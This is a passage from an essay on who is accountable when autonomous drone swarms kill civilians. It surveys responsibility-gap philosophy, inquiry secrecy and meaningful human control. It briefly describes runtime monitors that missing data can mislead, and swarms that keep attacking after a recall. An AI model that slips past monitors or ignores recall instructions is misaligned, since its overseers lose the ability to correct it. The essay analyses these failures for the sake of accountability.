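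Missing data can also make a swarm appear to be within its limits. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), drones shared a limit on their total radio emissions. When jamming silenced one drone, the monitor added up only the others' emissions and wrongly found the total within the limit. A clock that detected the missing data changed the verdict to "unknown". Likewise, if two armed drones fall silent and the others record eight attacks, the true number may be from eight to ten.

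The same researchers simulated 400 missions with four drones each. Combining all four drones' measurements separated missions that exceeded a limit on the swarm's total attacks from the rest almost perfectly, but one drone's measurements did no better than chance. A single recovered wreck would therefore be poor evidence of whether a swarm exceeded such a limit.

A consistent log cannot prove that the sensor data were true, so Oktenli's Lieber Institute article treats the integrity of the inputs as a separate obligation. After the attack on farm machinery in the expected-deception case, all 30 logs would place the drones inside the box. Investigators would find the error from the burnt machinery two kilometres away, or from raw satellite signals if the drones had saved them.

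Aviv Bar Zohar, a doctoral researcher at Israel's Reichman University, would focus the inquiry on what the last meaningful human decision was, what the weapon was allowed to do, what it did, and whether its actions fit the mission, the rules of engagement and the law. He would also ask who approved the weapon and what its manufacturer knew about its weaknesses.

Bar Zohar's LEGIT model combines legal review, explainability and evidence, governance, human involvement, and training and technology assessment. It requires states to assign duties and plan for evidence before a weapon flies, but it does not require a person to approve every action. He presents it as a research proposal, not an accepted standard. His word "meaningful" matters most, because an operator's one-second approval should not end the search for the person responsible. The outline leaves open who would conduct the inquiry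 and whether that body could make a government publish the answers.

### Destroyed drones and secret reports

An attack drone usually destroys its records on impact, but it could send a final one to another drone before diving. A 50-kilobyte picture takes 0.4 seconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. In the cautious plan for the 30-drone mission, the 20 unarmed scouts could bring these records home. Jamming might block the transfer, and drones that keep radio silence to avoid detection would not attempt it.

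Debris from a strike usually lies on the other side's territory. The Vincennes investigators had the ship's tapes but not the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, though they had asked Iran to help provide them. After a swarm attack, one side may likewise have the logs while the other has the debris. Ukrainian investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer because its makers had not encrypted it, but a more careful manufacturer would do so.

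Weapon fragments may show who carried out a strike without showing why the mistake happened. On 7 March, President Donald Trump blamed Iran for the Minab strike. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk the next day, and the United States was the only party to the war known to have that missile. Debris from a cheap drone made of commercial parts might not identify the army responsible as clearly.

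Armed forces have a good reason to keep some records secret, since an enemy who learned how a swarm recognises tanks could build better decoys. This justifies withholding images and code, but not the cause of an accident or the fact that someone has been disciplined. Outside investigators with security clearance could examine the sensitive material and publish their conclusions.

Governments can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites officials who said the Minab inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. The Russian news site 72news, drawing on reporting by The Atlantic, said the official causes were still unpublished on 22 November.

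The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by not declaring the inquiry complete. A deadline set from the date of the strike, with an interim report if investigators needed longer, would be much harder to avoid.

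## Whether some harm has no one responsible for it

Even a complete, published inquiry could end without finding anyone to blame. In the hidden-defect case, the commander, the testers and the programmers all took reasonable care, and the swarm still killed a pipe-laying crew because of how their lorry looked. Philosophers disagree about whether weapons that choose their own targets create a "responsibility gap", something worse than ordinary bad luck, in which a machine causes serious harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

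### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The operator can learn from the manual how a machine will behave, and so answers for its normal behaviour, while the manufacturer answers for anything else. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

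A learning machine does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on pictures it had taken on Mars, which were not part of the original program. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

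The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, because they must make errors to learn by trial and error. If the software in the 30-drone mission stops learning before launch, testers can at least examine a fixed program. But Matthias points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, even after training ends. Testers can only try inputs and watch the results, which is how they missed the lorry with the pipe.

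Matthias did not think society would give up learning machines. He noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. He wanted law and moral practice to find an answer for these machines too, but did not say what it should be.

### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion for war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error. It has registered that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be costly. His argument runs as follows:

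1. An army can fight justly only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unjust to hold programmers responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unjust to hold a commander responsible for a choice that the machine made.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

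Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that victims' right to a remedy, which includes a hearing before an independent body and reparations, depends on somebody being accountable.

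On the second premise, Sparrow compares programmers to parents whose children have left home. Programmers may also have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk.

The third premise is the most disputed. Sparrow accepts that commanders answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were no different. But he argues that if a future weapon really chose its own targets, punishing the commander would mean punishing a person for the weapon's decision. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be responsible themselves.

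Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would require it to suffer in a way that could move people to pity. A machine capable of that would have moral standing of its own, so sending it to war to spare a soldier would put another being with moral standing at risk.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept much of this but stress that it covers few machines, only those that choose their own aims and cannot suffer. The 30-drone swarm chooses which vehicles to attack, but the commander gave it the aim of destroying armour, so Sparrow's original argument does not apply to it. A weaker version does, because no person selected the pipe-laying crew's lorry and nobody could have expected the swarm to attack it.

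### Accidents without blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, dispute the first premise. They compare weapons to bridges. If a seven-ton lorry breaks a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

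On one account, a weapon's tolerance level is the reliability it ought to have. Regulators must set that level, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfils them and the weapon still kills a civilian, no one is to blame for that death.

Sparrow could accept some of this, because he concedes that accidents happen in every war and condemns only weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much risk an army may impose on civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller address that question with examples based on the philosopher James Lenman's work, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

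| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the others | 10 |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than the second but is hard to justify to the million people whose risk it multiplies by five. The last policy leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble it, since soldiers who stay at home would face no risk and civilians would face less than before. For this to hold, the weapons must endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Simpson and Müller leave open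 how often real weapons would meet both conditions.

Errors that all the drones share complicate this. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten of 10,000 civilian lorry drivers, and a swarm would kill only five, all of them carrying long pipes. While nobody knows about the flaw, the swarm seems to halve every driver's risk. Once the army knows, it can no longer tell drivers who carry pipes that the swarm makes them safer. Using the unchanged swarm near them would then resemble the third policy, even though the average risk is lower.

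*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) objects to comparing human forces with autonomous weapons. It replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argued that such weapons could target more accurately because they do not depend on human abilities. The paper argues that armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so treating military AI as a weapon that works alone is misleading. The criticism is fair, but an army can still compare two mixed forces if it counts all the errors each team makes, including those of a supervisor who trusts the software too much.

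Victims of an accident can have a remedy even when no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. Rebecca Crootof's proposed war torts would apply the same idea to states.

### The decision to launch

Simpson and Müller also reject the third premise, using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and sent them to kill. The children's limited maturity does not excuse him. He is responsible because he gave weapons to people who were not competent to use them. Kony's guilt is easy to establish because he wanted unjust killings, but Simpson and Müller think the same reasoning applies to someone who gives a learner driver the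 car keys and then fails to supervise.

On this view, a commander can be at fault just for activating a weapon they know to be unpredictable. The commander of the 30-drone mission does not control which vehicle the swarm will hit, but does control whether to launch it. The less predictable the swarm is, the stronger the reason not to launch it, and the more blame the commander deserves for doing so. On Sparrow's reasoning, the commander's responsibility instead shrinks as the weapon becomes harder to control, so commanders could reduce their blame by choosing a less predictable weapon.

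But a launch is culpable only if the risk was unreasonable. The risk was reasonable in the hidden-defect case, because the commander had taken precautions and every way of attacking the armoured vehicles carried some risk. This reply therefore covers only reckless and careless launches. For reasonable launches that end badly, Simpson and Müller must rely on their other claim, that some deaths in war are nobody's fault.

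### Shared and institutional responsibility

Matthias and Sparrow consider one candidate for responsibility at a time. In practice, dozens of people shape what a swarm does, and Longo describes how each can deflect responsibility. The designers can say they built only an early framework, the data scientists that they only chose the best measures of performance, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operators that they watched a system that acted by itself. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) offers a more hopeful view, treating every person and decision leading to a use of force as a point where accountability can apply.

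Sharing responsibility works well when several people each did something slightly wrong. For example, a tester might have left out a few difficult images, a planner might have used yesterday's traffic count, and an operator might have approved a blurred picture. Each deserves part of the blame. But if everyone involved acted reasonably, there is no fault to divide.

An institution can be at fault even when its members are not. Suppose the testers reasonably expect the planners to check for unusual civilian loads, and the planners reasonably expect the testers to have done so. Neither group is careless, but the army should have assigned the job to someone. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes much further, arguing that any AI accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent institutional choice, not from the technology.

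Longo reports that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which help to test this claim. The table applies them to the pipe-laying crew.

| Gap | What is missing | What could close it in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | Nothing, if everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision | Logs, and an engineer who can interpret them |
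| Public accountability | An official explanation to citizens | A published inquiry |
| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | A person with the job of looking for unusual civilian vehicles |

An army can do a great deal about three of the four gaps, so the claim that gaps result from institutional choices is largely right about those three. The claim is too strong for the fourth, culpability, because testing has to stop somewhere, and an army that stopped at a sensible point was not negligent merely because one more test image would have revealed the fault.

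Punishing an institution raises Sparrow's problem again, because an army, like a drone, cannot suffer. Champagne and Tonkens answer a similar point about companies by saying that a fine works because the people behind the company lose money. When a state pays, the money comes from taxpayers, who had less to do with the attack than anyone in the army. Demanding compensation and reform from an institution therefore makes more sense than trying to punish it.

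The premise about the machine is harder to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges it, but most proposals for dealing with an offending robot amount to repair. Reprogramming all 30 drones could prevent a second attack on a pipe lorry, but, as Champagne and Tonkens say of such proposals, nobody would have been held responsible for the first.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

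Champagne and Tonkens propose to fill the responsibility gap by agreement. Before an army deploys autonomous weapons, a high-ranking person, such as a general or the president, would publicly accept what Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility for whatever the weapons do. That person would take the blame and the punishment for a massacre even if only the agreement connected them to it, and would also get the credit if the weapons behaved well.

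They compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's conduct as part of the job. They admit that the mechanism resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. The mechanism should also encourage caution, because a general who could go to prison for a swarm's mistakes would want to see the test results before signing. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons.

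#### What a signature can do

Consent can make someone liable to pay. A person who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank money if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor has done nothing wrong. It is much less clear that consent can make someone blameworthy. Suppose two generals sign the same document for identical swarms. One has studied the tests and demanded a smaller search area, and the other has signed without reading. If both swarms hit a civilian lorry, the generals are equally liable, but only the second deserves blame, for deciding carelessly rather than for consenting.

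Courts also do not let an innocent person volunteer to serve a murderer's sentence. By signing, a general could reasonably commit to explaining the attack to the families, cooperating with an inquiry and giving up the command. These duties are a real burden, and they meet part of Sparrow's demand that relatives get an answer. Imprisoning a general who had taken every reasonable precaution would only make it look as if somebody had been guilty.

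#### Whether soldiers consent freely

Champagne and Tonkens say that an agreement to accept responsibility does not count if it was coerced, and that the person who applied the pressure would probably be responsible instead. Front-line soldiers could formally record that they were unwilling to use the weapons. That safeguard is weak in an organisation that runs on orders, because a captain who refuses to sign may lose the command or any hope of promotion, and a conscript may face a court martial. A president can refuse and stay in office. The proposal is therefore most plausible for people at the top, who can also cancel a weapon or pay for more tests.

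Consent must also be informed. A general who does not have the swarm's error rates in snow, at dusk or on crowded roads does not know what they are accepting. Unlike a patient who joins a medical trial, the general consents to being blamed, while civilians who did not consent bear the risk of death.

#### Too little blame or too much

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) examines a related proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who call accepting responsibility in advance a "moral gambit" and would allow it only for non-lethal uses. Chomanski doubts that armed forces would enforce that responsibility. His main example is the 2021 Kabul drone strike, for which no one was punished. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relied largely on soldiers' own accounts and that a commanding officer could block any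 prosecution.

Strict enforcement might instead make people too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team's supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski fears that commanders might leave life-saving autonomous weapons unused for the same reason. He adds that some scholars think UN peacekeepers still fear penalties for acting more than for failing to act, long after the massacre of about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995.

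The comparison with insulin works only for a proven weapon. The reviewers had compelling evidence that the drug was safe. Few commanders would have similar evidence for a new swarm, and those without it would be right to hesitate.

### The moral crumple zone

While philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible, organisations may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied prominent accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and found that responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

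A swarm supervisor who has to answer a prompt every seven seconds could easily be blamed for a wrong attack that others helped cause. The log records that the supervisor pressed "approve", but much less about the officials who decided that seven seconds were enough or the company that designed the screen. Longo warns that requiring a human in the loop can make this worse by encouraging people to rubber-stamp decisions and by shifting responsibility from designers to front-line staff.

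An Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer over the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. That officer partly fits the description, because other people had designed the safeguard that gave the officer's order a second meaning, but the officer could still have aborted the missile in flight. Almost no one took the blame after the Flight 655 and Kabul strikes, so blaming a junior person is a risk but not the usual outcome.

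Longo cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. These could help an inquiry tell a negligent operator from a crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. A supervisor whose link has failed lacks the power, and one with a picture 12 pixels wide lacks the information. A supervisor who saw a red cross clearly, had a minute to stop the attack and did nothing had both the power and the information, and should not escape responsibility by blaming the software.

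Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would be dangerous if armies applied it to operators. If every operator had to accept responsibility for the swarm as a condition of the job, the army would have someone on each mission who had agreed in advance to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

### Tracking and tracing

It would be better to build systems that leave fewer gaps in responsibility. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control, and Longo applies them to swarms.

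- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. A swarm has to represent its surroundings accurately enough for the task, and has to follow the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible for it.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person in its design or use who understands its capabilities, its possible effects and their own role in producing them. In Longo's version, this can also be an institution.

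Testers can check for tracking by changing a morally important fact and seeing whether the swarm's behaviour changes. If they paint a red cross on an armoured vehicle and the swarm attacks it anyway, the swarm does not track the reason for sparing ambulances. If they send a recall and the drones continue, the swarm does not track the commander's new instruction.

Neither condition requires a person to watch every attack. A swarm that has no radio link but reliably avoids buildings tracks one important reason better than a swarm whose exhausted operator approves everything. But the swarm without a link cannot track an instruction its commander gives after launch.

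Responsibility is hard to trace because different people know different things about a swarm. The programmer knows how the software classifies vehicles but has never seen the road, while the commander knows the road but may not realise that agreement among 30 drones is weak evidence. Placing them in the same chain of command does not help unless someone combines their knowledge. The remedy is to make one person learn enough about both the software and the road before launch, or to forbid the launch.

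These conditions describe good control but don't set a threshold for it. A swarm that recognises 99% of ambulances tracks the reason for sparing them better than one that recognises 90%, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

### What a swarm adds

Much of this applies equally to a single autonomous drone. Having many contributors is not new either, since many people contributed to the Kunduz and Minab strikes. A swarm may add suppliers and programs, but that only enlarges the existing problem.

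Group behaviour adds a more serious problem, because it can cause harm even if every supplier's drone passed its tests. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* argues that a robotic swarm inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their advantages, and concludes that lawyers may have to rethink the legal order for such weapons. It would help if armies first made whoever combines the drones into a swarm answerable for testing how the group behaves, since that person chooses to create the group. If an army gives nobody that job, the army is at fault.

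Swarms also cause harm that people can predict in general but not in detail. If all the drones in a 30-drone mission make the same errors and there are ten civilian lorries in the box, the mission has a 9.6% chance of misreading at least one lorry. A commander who flies one mission will probably avoid an error. A headquarters that orders 100 such missions, with different lorries and independent errors each time, should expect misreadings in nine or ten of them, and the chance of at least one misreading is 99.996% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). People at headquarters can therefore be almost certain that some driver will be in danger, even though they can't know which one.

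Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind, because knowing that most lifts work well does not explain who is responsible for the one that fails. That is true for someone who runs a single lift or mission, but for the official who decides how many missions to fly, the statistic describes the foreseeable result of the decision. The decision can still be justified if the alternatives would kill more civilians, as the decision to use artillery sometimes is. But the official cannot call the deaths unforeseeable, and is a better person to question than the operator on duty that day.
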